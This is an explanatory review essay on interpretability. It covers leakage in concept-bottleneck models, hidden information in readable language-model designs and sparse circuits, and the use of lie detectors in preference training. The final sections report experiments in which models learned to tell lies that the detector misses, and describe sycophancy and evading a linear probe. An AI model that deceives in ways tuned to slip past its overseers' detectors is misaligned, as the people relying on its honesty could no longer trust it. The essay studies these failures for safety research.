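In the 2026 position paper *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, who helped design concept embedding models, argues that the field should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga's reason is that concept sets are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. Concept sets generated automatically by large models still give lower accuracy than ordinary networks. $I(Y; X \mid C)$ is therefore above zero in most real applications, and a model that uses only the concepts has to be less accurate than one that uses the image freely. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in which people put accuracy before interpretability, and concludes that a leak-free model will often be useless in practice.

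What matters on this view is whether the extra information gets in the way of the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga splits each concept's representation into a part $\bar{C}_i$, which an intervention overwrites, and a residual $R_i$, which it leaves alone. Leakage is benign under two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the residuals contain what the concepts lack, so $I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$.
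- **Localisation:** the part that an intervention overwrites still tells the head what the true concept would, so $I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$. The subscript $-i$ means all the other concepts.

In the biopsy example, with grade as the only concept, sufficiency requires 1 bit and localisation requires 0.5.

| Contents of the residual | What the residual adds to grade | What grade adds to the residual | Right treatment |
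|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0.5 bits | 50% |
| Whether the cancer has spread | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 100% |
| The treatment itself | 1 bit | 0 bits | 100% |

Only the middle row is benign. In the last row the recommendations are just as good, but correcting the grade changes nothing.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. It is the task loss when someone has set every concept by hand to its true value:

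$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, L_y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big) \,\big]$$

The true values overwrite anything hidden in the concept scores, so extra information can lower this loss only if it is in the residual. Training therefore encourages the model to put that information there. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled unit without this incentive and found that the labelled scores still leaked.

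The paper proves that minimising $L_{\text{int}}$ achieves sufficiency if interventions affect only the concepts. It does not prove localisation, which matters because the last two rows of the table both give an $L_{\text{int}}$ of zero. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that training will tend to find the benign solution because learning to use the true concepts, which the head already receives, is simpler than encoding the same information a second time.

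### Twenty-two concepts and five hundred spare units

The main experiment tests this on the birds with 22 of the 112 concepts. Without $L_{\text{int}}$, several leaky models hardly improved, or got worse, when the researcher corrected their concepts. One was a hybrid model with 500 unlabelled units alongside the 22 concept scores. With $L_{\text{int}}$, all of these models responded well to corrections, and training a concept embedding model took only 10 per cent longer.

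After this training, the hybrid model identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independently trained model with minimal leakage. The two models' concept scores were about equally good, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939.

Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with no concept loss, repeatedly overwriting 22 of its units with the true concept values during training. The network learned to respond to these corrections, and the 22 units came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81 even when they weren't overwritten. This supports the simplicity hypothesis, since nothing had directly rewarded the units for matching the labels.

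The pattern also appeared on four other tasks: classifying the birds with all 312 original, noisy concepts; ten kinds of object with automatically generated concepts; animals with only 9 of 85 concepts; and 717 kinds of scene with about 20 pictures each. On the scenes, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75 per cent of the residual units during training to stop the model memorising pictures.

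In the animal results, a jointly trained model with no residual and one soft score per concept was more accurate than the independent model before any corrections, but its accuracy dropped as corrections overwrote the extra information in its scores. Leakage therefore seems to be benign only when the extra information is stored where interventions don't overwrite it. The hybrid model stores it in what is effectively a side channel, so its results support adding a side channel more than they support tolerating leakage in the concept scores.

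### Does leakage make a model less interpretable?

Espinosa Zarlenga calls most claims that leakage harms interpretability unfalsifiable, because they don't define interpretability testably. By the usual measures (concept accuracy, response to interventions and the weights of the label head), the hybrid model does as well as the independent model, which has less leakage, or better. Of the five bottleneck units with the largest weights for each species, the hybrid shared an average of 4.31 with the independent model. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. Without $L_{\text{int}}$, the hybrid shared only 2.01 with the independent model.

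This shows that the two heads rank the concepts similarly, but not that the concepts determine most of the hybrid model's answers. A unit's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its activation. Concept scores stay between 0 and 1, while the unlabelled activations have no such limit, and 500 small contributions can add up to more than five large ones. The hybrid model is also 26 points more accurate than the independent one, though their concept scores are nearly the same, so the unlabelled units must determine many of its answers.

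Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that even a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions if its concept set is incomplete. This seems to confuse explaining a prediction with explaining the fact being predicted. A leak-free biopsy model can't explain why a patient needs drugs, because its concepts leave out metastases. But its recommendation depends only on the grade, so the grade fully explains the recommendation, even when the recommendation is wrong. In a leaky model, the grade may explain neither the patient's need for drugs nor the recommendation.

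The paper's point about partial explanations is stronger. Doctors' explanations also leave things out, and a model that is right far more often and can explain part of each answer may well be the better tool, depending on what its user has to do.

### Back to the biopsy

The clinician in Parisini and colleagues' example needs to judge whether a recommendation is sound, and to correct it safely if a concept is wrong. A leaking grade score makes both difficult. Suppose the score is 0.99 for a high-grade tumour that has spread and 0.97 for one that has not. The clinician sees a score of 0.97, agrees that the tumour is high-grade, and sets the score to 1 to confirm it. Because 1 is closer to 0.99 than to 0.97, the head may switch its recommendation from surgery to drugs, even though the clinician only confirmed a grade that was already right.

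Training with $L_{\text{int}}$ should largely prevent this, because evidence of metastases would stay in the residual while the clinician changed the grade. Good intervention performance is evidence that people can correct such a model. But it is an average over test images similar to the training images, with true labels as the corrections. In concept embedding models, good performance can also come partly from the alignment leakage that Parisini and colleagues found. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that interventions can fail badly when the data change, and does not try to rebut the worry that leakage lets models exploit spurious correlations. For instance, the model might treat a stain on the slide as evidence of metastases. The clinician could then correct every labelled concept and still get the wrong recommendation.

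Intervention performance is even less informative about whether a clinician can judge the recommendation. The benign model in the table is right for every patient and responds perfectly to a corrected grade. Yet a clinician who sees "high grade" next to "drug treatment" cannot tell that suspected metastases determined the recommendation, or that a scan would be worth ordering.

People can't tell from a leaking score alone that it encodes information beyond its named concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

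A declared side channel at least shows that the model's predictions depend on more than the labelled concepts. The completeness score measures how much those concepts leave out on average, and with a channel like Havasi and colleagues', the clinician could also run the model with the channel on and off for a single patient. If the model recommends drugs with the channel on but is undecided between drugs and surgery with it off, something outside the labelled concepts decided the recommendation. For this test to be reliable, the labelled concepts should be hard, because soft scores can still leak information even when the model has a side channel.

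The comparison doesn't show what that something is. Havasi and colleagues suggest inspecting the unlabelled units and adding any that match a human concept to the labelled set. In the invented example, if one of those units tracked metastases, adding it would complete the concept set and give the clinician a "cancer has spread" score to check against a scan.

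## Do language models built to be readable move information elsewhere?

One extra concept can give a biopsy model all the concepts it needs, but nobody can list every concept a language model needs to predict the next word of recipes, court rulings and computer code. If developers make some of a language model's internals readable, its other internals still have to carry the information that the readable ones leave out.

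Most language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass each token's activations through alternating attention and feedforward layers. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feedforward layers process each token separately. Researchers usually call a single activation inside a feedforward layer a neuron.

### An activation function for tidier neurons

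Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition: a network represents more features than it has neurons, so it spreads features across neurons and lets them overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this at Anthropic by changing the non-linear function in the feedforward layers to

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

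Large values now suppress small ones. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) stays roughly the same, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. This preserves a feature that has its own neuron but removes most of a feature spread over four neurons.

The new function made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The researchers then applied layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, to the function's output. With this change, the models performed as well as ordinary ones, and many neurons still looked interpretable.

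Normalisation can also bring back what the function suppressed. Suppose a feature is spread over four neurons as (1, −1, 1, −1). The function reduces it to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), which is small compared with a neuron at 4. Normalisation then subtracts the mean of 0.19 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.25, which restores (1, −1, 1, −1). The researchers inspected activations before this step, but later layers receive the normalised values.

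Elhage and colleagues also point out that the denominator in their formula has no effect on the model's outputs. It divides the whole vector by one number, and normalisation cancels the division. Removing the denominator would still make the activations look different to anyone inspecting them.

To measure interpretability, some of the researchers judged 660 neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, typically looking at 20 passages that activated it strongly, and called the neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest responses.

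| Model size | Ordinary model | With SoLU and normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

At 64 layers, the difference is about five neurons out of sixty, which could easily be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU fell about halfway between the other two.

To look for the hidden features, one of the researchers then took a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right" and sorted about a thousand examples of its activity from before and after normalisation. Weak responses were much more likely to be unrelated to left or right after normalisation than before. The check was informal and he knew which examples were which, but the effect was large. The paper warns that looking only at activations from before normalisation could "create a false sense that one understands all the features".

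The researchers still considered the design an improvement, because they understood many more features than before. They later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their interpretability rating. The rating covers only a neuron's strong responses, and a neuron that has one meaning when it responds strongly can have several when it responds weakly. They were especially doubtful of the rating for designs optimised to give strong responses a single meaning.

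### Concept targets that contain the answer

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) attached a layer of named concepts to an existing language model. They built one version to classify text and another to write it.

For the classifier, the researchers ask ChatGPT for concepts that suit each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A second model scores how similar each review is to each concept, and these scores become the training targets for the concept layer. The scores are often wrong, so they set a concept's target to 0 when it comes from the list for one class and the review belongs to another.

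Suppose a customer loves the food but leaves a bad review because of the price. "Amazing flavors" is on the positive list, so the correction sets its target to 0, even though the customer wrote that the food was amazing. Any concept with a target above 0 then reveals the class of the review. The developers put the answer directly into the concept labels, whereas in the bird models it got into the concept scores through the task loss.

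The correction raised average accuracy on four datasets from 92.9 to 96.5 per cent, close to the 96.7 per cent that an ordinary fine-tuned model reached. Sun and colleagues interpret the gain as evidence that their method corrects inaccurate concept scores. They may be right, but accuracy would also rise if the targets contained the answer.

Human raters scored how well the concept names matched the texts at 4.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.75 for an earlier approach. But they saw only the texts that activated each unit most strongly, so this rating, like Anthropic's, doesn't cover weaker activations.

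Another of their experiments hints at what the units contain. When the researchers switched off the "overpriced" unit, the classifier changed 2,726 reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79 per cent of these reviews strongly implied that something was overpriced. The other 564 may have changed because the unit had also learned general negativity, which the corrected targets would encourage, although that model may have missed some complaints.

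### Removing concepts from the unlabelled layer

In the version that writes text, Sun and colleagues put an unsupervised layer, which has no labels, next to the concept layer to hold what the concepts leave out. A final linear layer uses both to score every possible next token. For news articles, the only concepts are four topics (world, sport, business and technology), so the unsupervised layer has to carry nearly all the other information needed to write the text.

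This is a declared side channel. As usual, the danger is that it could also carry the topic and make the "sport" unit redundant. To prevent this, the researchers use adversarial training. They train a linear classifier to predict the topic from the unsupervised layer, while training that layer towards activations for which the classifier gives every topic the same probability.

To test the result, they set one concept unit to 100 and the others to 0, then let the model write 100 tokens without a prompt. Another classifier judged whether the text belonged to the chosen class.

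| | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News | Encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept detection, adversarial | 96.4% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| Concept detection, not adversarial | 96.8% | 98.3% | 94.2% | 99.3% |
| Steering, adversarial | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Steering, not adversarial | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Choosing a class at random | 50% | 50% | 25% | 7% |

Adversarial training improved steering a lot on every dataset. (Sun and colleagues describe steering without it as close to random, but that is accurate only for the film reviews.) The concept units, however, detected topics equally well with and without adversarial training. An accurate concept score is therefore poor evidence that the score influences what the model writes.

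The steering results show that the concept units gained influence. They don't show that the unsupervised layer lost the topic, because the adversary was only a linear classifier. Here is an invented code that would get past it, using two unlabelled activations:

| Activations | Topic | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | sport | goal |
| (−1, −1) | sport | match |
| (1, −1) | business | shares |
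| (−1, 1) | business | profits |

If the four cases are equally common, each activation averages zero for both topics. A linear classifier then minimises its loss by giving sport and business 50 per cent each every time, which is exactly the result the adversarial training is designed to produce. The final layer is also linear, but it scores each word separately. With weights of (5, 5) for "goal", (−5, −5) for "match", (5, −5) for "shares" and (−5, 5) for "profits", it picks the right word in all four cases.

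Nobody has shown that the trained models use such a code. Fitting a non-linear probe to the finished unsupervised layer could test for one, but Sun and colleagues' evaluation doesn't include this test. It also doesn't include a fresh linear probe, which might succeed where the original classifier failed, since that classifier was trained against a layer that kept changing.

Steering is also easier without a prompt, because no earlier text pulls the output towards another topic. The researchers' chatbot is harder to steer because it has to respond to a user's question. It has separate units for harmless and harmful questions and for harmless and toxic replies. Interventions on the reply units worked 91 per cent of the time, which is good but not fully reliable.

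The concept layer's position also lets information bypass it. The layer comes after the whole underlying language model, just before the model chooses a token. When the model processes the next token, its attention layers use the earlier tokens' activations from below the concept layer. Intervening on "sport" can influence later words through the word it helped to choose, but it doesn't change the activations already computed for the earlier text.

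### 133,000 concepts and a residual

The company Guide Labs has applied a similar idea to Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, the model's embedding, a vector of activations, is the sum of three parts: about 33,000 "known" concepts that training ties to human labels, about 100,000 "discovered" concepts that the model learns on its own, and a residual for the rest. The company's *Steerling-8B* reports that the model scores higher on average across seven benchmarks than LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B, two models from 2023, and used less training compute.

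Guide Labs argues for building concepts in from the start because activations can be split up in infinitely many ways, and nothing in a finished model shows which way is right. Labels help with this for the known concepts, but part of the problem remains because someone still has to work out what each discovered concept means after training. The company shows a sample of 50 discovered concepts, or one in two thousand.

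A large number of concepts doesn't tell us how much the residual matters. If the last layer is linear, as it is in most language models, each possible word's score is a sum:

$$s_w = u_w^\top k + u_w^\top d + u_w^\top r$$

Here $k$, $d$ and $r$ are the known, discovered and residual parts, and $u_w$ holds the weights for word $w$. It would be natural to report what share of the score comes from each part, but that share can mislead. Suppose the model is choosing between "safe" and "unsafe", with these invented contributions:

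| Part | "safe" | "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Discovered concepts | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Residual | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The residual supplies only about 5 per cent of the score for "safe", but without it the two words are equally likely, and with it "safe" has a probability of 73 per cent. The important measure is therefore how much each part contributes to the *difference* between the candidate words' scores. Even this measure would miss any leakage into the known concepts, like the leakage in the image models.

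A forum post also called *Steerling-8B* objects that training activations to align with labelled concepts could make the model look interpretable even if those concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tools people use to interpret it.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* gives a partial answer. It shows examples in which intervening on a concept removed it from the model's output, so at least those concepts have a causal effect. But if the residual held a second copy of some concepts, removal would fail for those and work for others. A failure rate over many concepts would be better evidence of whether this happens than successful examples are.

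### Few connections, no prescribed concepts

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code without telling the model which concepts to use. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections and it was difficult to spread a concept over many neurons.

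They then searched for circuits, the smallest parts of the network that could do a simple task on their own. To test a circuit, they froze everything outside it at its average activation and checked whether the circuit could still choose correctly between two possible next tokens. On average over 20 tasks, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance.

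One circuit determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention layer copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The circuit needs only nine connections.

Gao and colleagues also count what their explanations leave out. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 32 of which do something else. The explanation of a circuit that counts nested brackets leaves out more. The circuit's six channels have 283 connections, and the simplified account omits 11 more attention channels and 48 neurons with another 1,217 connections.

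The bracket circuit stores information in the size of an activation, as the leaky bird scores did, but this time the researchers worked out what the size means. The circuit averages a "bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, so a nested list gives a larger value than a flat one. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list as if it were flat. The full model, with nothing removed, made this mistake. Correctly predicting an unexpected failure is strong evidence that they read the circuit faithfully. Ordinary models of similar ability had the same weakness.

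That was one of three circuits Gao and colleagues examined by hand, chosen because they looked simple. In harder tasks, concepts were spread across several nodes that also did other things. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so the researchers don't expect the method to produce a frontier model.

### Circuits that appear when the rest is deleted

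A small circuit can do a task even if the full model doesn't use that circuit. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on short stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the next word should be "is" after a sentence with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. The models would not have learned this from the stories, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95 per cent accuracy. The circuit for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

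Deleting parts of a network can create an ability that the full network lacks. Suppose one node raises the score for "is" by 5 after male names and another lowers it by 5. In the full model they cancel out, but deleting the second leaves the first as a working circuit for the nonsense task. A comment under Drori's post proposes a stricter test, which removes random or deliberately awkward selections of the nodes outside the circuit instead of all of them. In this example, the circuit would fail whenever the test left the second node in.

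Drori also found that a node's meaning could change between networks. One node responded negatively to female names in the reduced network but positively to male names in the full one. In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search for circuits used only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits it found did this, and they were wrong whenever both people had the same gender. The full model got 81 per cent of those sentences right, so it can't have been relying on this method.

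Layer normalisation can also let a few nodes that contribute little in the full model determine the pruned model's answer. With most of the network gone, the activations reaching the final normalisation are smaller, so it scales them up more. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, the search needed much larger circuits for the same accuracy. Holding the scaling constant made circuits from a larger model generalise better but those from a smaller model generalise worse, so it only partly solves the problem.

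Drori's searches set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages, and Drori acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful (and larger) circuits. The results are evidence against the search method, but they are little evidence about whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) addresses that question by examining single weights, since one weight can take part in many circuits. It finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models have an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models.

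### Measured or assumed harmless?

Elhage and colleagues looked for the information their design had hidden and found signs of it in one neuron's weak responses. Gao and colleagues counted the connections outside their circuits and tested what happened without them, though Drori's results show that this test is too easy to pass. Neither group measured how much information remained outside the readable parts of the model.

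The evidence for the concept-based designs mostly concerns the named part. Sun and colleagues' steering scores and Guide Labs' concept removals show that named concepts can change the output. Sun and colleagues base their assumption that the unlabelled part is harmless on a linear classifier that the layer was trained to defeat. Yet these designs should be the easiest to check, because they keep the unlabelled information in a known place. A researcher could test whether a new non-linear probe can still predict the named concepts from the unlabelled part, then switch that part off and see which of the model's choices change.

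## Does training with a lie detector make a language model honest?

Developers can also leave a language model's design unchanged and use a lie detector to help decide which replies training encourages. The model might then stop lying, or it might keep telling the lies that the detector misses.

The idea of training with a lie detector comes from a weakness in preference learning, where people compare pairs of replies and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. Cundy (2025) points out in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that this can reward deception, because tricking people is sometimes easier than solving their problem.

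### Cheap labellers with an alarm

Cundy and Gleave assume that expensive labellers recognise and reject lies, while cheap labellers miss them and tend to prefer them to the truth. In the proposed scheme, a developer pays for a few expensive labels, trains a lie detector on them, and runs it on all the other replies. Only the replies it flags go to an expensive labeller.

DolusChat, the dataset built to test the scheme, contains 65,000 conversations written by commercial language models. Each has background facts, a user's question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one, an AI guide to a virtual museum has a log entry saying that a company's display about its net-zero emissions is made up. A visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified the company's efforts, and the deceptive reply is that outside auditors have. A reply counts as deceptive only if the earlier conversation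 directly contradicts it, so nobody has to guess what the model believes.

The detector is a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It gets 5 per cent of the conversations, 2,925 for fitting it and 325 for choosing its threshold. Another 5 per cent are for the final test, and the remaining 58,500 are for preference learning. The detector's AUC is 0.993, but it can still miss many lies, depending on the threshold. Its sensitivity, the share of lies it catches, is about 68 per cent when it raises false alarms on 0.1 per cent of truthful replies, and about 91 per cent when it raises them on 1 per cent. Catching over 99 per cent of lies means false alarms on more than a tenth of truthful replies. Each false alarm leads to an expensive review, so a developer has a financial reason to accept a lower sensitivity.

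The detector is used only to help label the 58,500 pairs. It reads the activations of the original model, not those of the model being trained. The trained model can therefore evade the detector only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations.

### Two points for an uncaught lie

Instead of hiring people, Cundy and Gleave simulate the labellers. A truthful reply has a reward of 1, a caught lie −1 and an uncaught lie 2. The chance that a labeller prefers reply $a$ to reply $b$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

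$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{R_a}}{e^{R_a} + e^{R_b}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_a - R_b)}}$$

An uncaught lie is 1 point ahead of the truth, so it wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73 per cent. A caught lie is 2 points behind, so it wins with probability $1/(1+e^{2})$, or 12 per cent. The paper gives 5 per cent for a caught lie, but this seems to be a slip. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a post about the same study from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the truth beat a caught lie 88 per cent of the time, which agrees with the formula. (A gap of 3 points would give 5 per cent, and 3 is the gap between a caught lie and an uncaught one.)

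If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, the average reward for a lie is

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

This is less than the reward of 1 for telling the truth whenever $t$ is above one third. So with nearly every detector in the study, a model that lied at random would earn less reward than an honest one.

The same formula shows why a developer might want the scheme. In an example from the paper, one in ten of 120,000 replies is a lie. A cheap detector that catches 80 per cent of lies requires about 18,000 expensive reviews, including those needed to train it, and lowers the average reward for a lie to −0.4. Spending the same 18,000 reviews on random replies would catch only 15 per cent of lies and leave the average reward at about 1.5, so lying would still be rewarded.

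### GRPO and DPO

Cundy and Gleave trained models on these labels with two algorithms.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. It needs a reward model, a separate network trained on the labels to score any reply. For each question, the language model writes a group of eight replies and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. It then makes replies that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

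Suppose a group contains six truthful replies, one caught lie and one uncaught lie, and the reward model scores them all correctly. The average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.78. Each truthful reply gets +0.16, the caught lie gets −2.40 and the uncaught lie gets +1.44, so training reinforces the uncaught lie nine times as strongly as any truthful reply. If that lie becomes more likely, it will appear in more of the later groups, where training can reinforce it again.

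Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses neither a reward model nor new replies. It learns from the fixed pairs, and in its basic form the loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the reply the labeller preferred and $y^-$ is the other, $\pi$ is the probability the model in training gives a reply, $\pi_0$ is the probability from a fixed reference model, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the other. A DPO model can still learn a general tendency to lie from the pairs. But it never generates new lies and receives scores for them during training, so it has less chance to learn which lies the detector misses.

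### Ninety-three per cent lies, or eight

The table shows three of the trained models. The last column comes from their replies to 100 test questions, and the two before it follow from the reward formulas.

| Algorithm | Lies the detector catches | Labels that favour the lie | Average reward for a lie | Replies that are lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 0.29 | 93% |
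| DPO | 82% | 23% | −0.46 | 15% |
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | −0.85 | 8% |

In the first row, the labels rank the truthful reply higher in 62 per cent of pairs, yet the model lies almost every time. It can't have learned to lie from the average label. Nearly all its replies score below the detector's threshold, so it has learned to tell the kind of lie the detector misses.

*Avoiding AI Deception* reports that GRPO models switched quite suddenly from deception to honesty as the detector caught a larger share of lies. They lied more than 85 per cent of the time when it caught 60 to 70 per cent of lies, and less than 25 per cent of the time when it caught over 80 per cent. The paper puts the switch at about 60, 70 or 75 per cent in different passages.

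With DPO, deception rose gradually as the lie detector's sensitivity fell. It stayed under 25 per cent at the sensitivities Cundy and Gleave consider realistic and, according to the post, never went above 65 per cent.

The original Llama model lied in 22 per cent of its replies before any of this training, so a DPO model that lies 20 per cent of the time is hardly more honest than the model it came from. Some of the original model's lies came in conversations that describe someone forcing the assistant to lie, and others were trivial. The detector mostly stopped biased labels from making the model worse, since without it those labels would have favoured lies in 73 per cent of pairs. The GRPO model in the last row, however, seems to have improved. GPT-4o decided which replies were lies and agreed with human judges on 91 of 100, so small differences between low rates mean little.

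Model size made no clear difference to how often the models lied. Cundy and Gleave ran GRPO on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. All three rarely lied when the detector caught over 90 per cent of lies. When it caught fewer, the results were too noisy to show a trend.

Many of the deceptive GRPO model's lies still scored well above truthful replies, though below the detector's threshold. Training on the detector's labels would encourage this, because a lie just below the threshold earns as much reward as one far below it. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies but also caused more false alarms.

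### What a KL penalty does to a rare lie

The GRPO models also paid a KL penalty, a training cost for moving their output probabilities away from those of a reference model. The reference was the same Llama model after ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies, and it seldom lied. Training maximises the average of

$$R(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

over the model's replies $y$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model gives a reply ten times the probability that the reference does, that reply costs it $2.3\beta$.

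In theory, the best possible model under this objective takes the reference model's probabilities and rescales them:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model tells a lie that the detector misses once in a thousand replies and is truthful otherwise. Such a lie earns one more point of reward than a truthful reply, which multiplies its odds by $e^{1/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Factor | How often the best model lies |
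|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |

Real training doesn't follow these figures exactly, partly because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. But they show that a modest change in the penalty can determine whether a rare kind of lie takes over. They also show that how well the penalty works depends on how honest the reference model is. If the reference model told uncaught lies in 10 per cent of its replies, the best model at $\beta = 0.5$ would tell them in 45 per cent.

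The experiments show a similar pattern. When the detector caught about 68 per cent of lies and the penalty $\beta$ was below 0.05, about 90 per cent of replies were uncaught lies. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.5 cut deception from a peak of 95 per cent to as little as 25 per cent. Replies also became repetitive and formulaic when the penalty was weakest. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 91 per cent of lies.

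The KL penalty, which developers usually think of as a way to keep a model's text fluent, also kept the model honest here. This is a little worrying because, as Cundy and Gleave note, developers of reasoning models now give the penalty a smaller and smaller weight $\beta$.

### The incentive to lie never goes away

An undetected lie earns a reward of 2 and the truth earns 1, however sensitive the detector is. Raising the sensitivity from 60 to 99 per cent cuts the number of undetected lies in the preference data from 23,400 to 585, but it doesn't reduce the reward for each one. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the best strategy under their scheme is still to deceive, provided the detector misses the lie.

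So the honest GRPO models were honest because training did not find the highest reward, most likely because the reward model was trained on too few uncaught lies to learn what distinguishes them. Cundy and Gleave tested this with a stronger reward model, trained on the actual rewards (2, 1 and −1) and not just on which reply had the higher reward. It identified about 70 per cent of uncaught lies when the detector caught 60 per cent of all lies, but only about 35 per cent when the detector caught 88 per cent.

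They doubt that this explains everything, because deception jumped from about 25 to about 90 per cent over a range where the reward model improved only gradually. One possible explanation is that GRPO needs to find only one kind of uncaught lie that reliably scores above the truth, and a small improvement in the reward model might make one available.

With the stronger reward model, training produced honest models only when the detector caught more than about 75 per cent of lies, compared with about 60 per cent for the ordinary one. The detector and the conversations were the same both times, so a sensitivity that is safe for one training run may be unsafe for another that learns more from the same data. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch over 90 per cent of lies, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee that a larger model will be honest. Larger models do make better detectors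 possible, with the AUC rising from 0.981 at 1 billion weights to 0.995 at 70 billion. But larger models also tend to need fewer examples to learn, and the researchers did not run the full training on the 70-billion-weight model.

A very sensitive detector can increase deception if the developer trusts it too much. In one version of the scheme, every flagged reply gets −1 without human review, which would save about 48,600 reviews in a typical case. Early results were similar to those of the main experiment while the detector caught up to about 90 per cent of lies. Above that, deception began to rise again. The detector was then also penalising many truthful replies, and Cundy and Gleave suspect that these false alarms gave the reward model extra information about how the detector works.

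The set-up offers more chances to learn deception than real data would, because every pair contains a lie and cheap labellers prefer the average uncaught lie to the truth. In other ways it makes honesty easier to achieve, since the detector's training data closely resemble the test data, the expensive labellers always recognise a lie, and the starting model had already been trained in honesty. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), a later FAR.AI post, calls the performance of such detectors on unfamiliar data under-explored. It suggests that lie detectors could eventually help to make models aligned as well as to monitor them, but adds that "the research is not there yet".

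### Picking the least sycophantic of 32 replies

If the outcome depends on how thoroughly training searches for high rewards, a weak search should be safer. An earlier experiment fits this. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tried to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Their probe reads the activations of the reward model, not those of the language model that writes the replies. They subtract its sycophancy score $S$ from the ordinary reward $R$:

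$$\hat{R} = R - \lambda S$$

With the chosen weight $\lambda$, the penalty varies between replies about three quarters as much as the ordinary reward. The researchers trained the probe on just under 400 examples, and it classified 94 per cent of a held-out set correctly. An early version classified any agreement with the user as sycophantic, so they added examples in which the user is right and agreement is fine.

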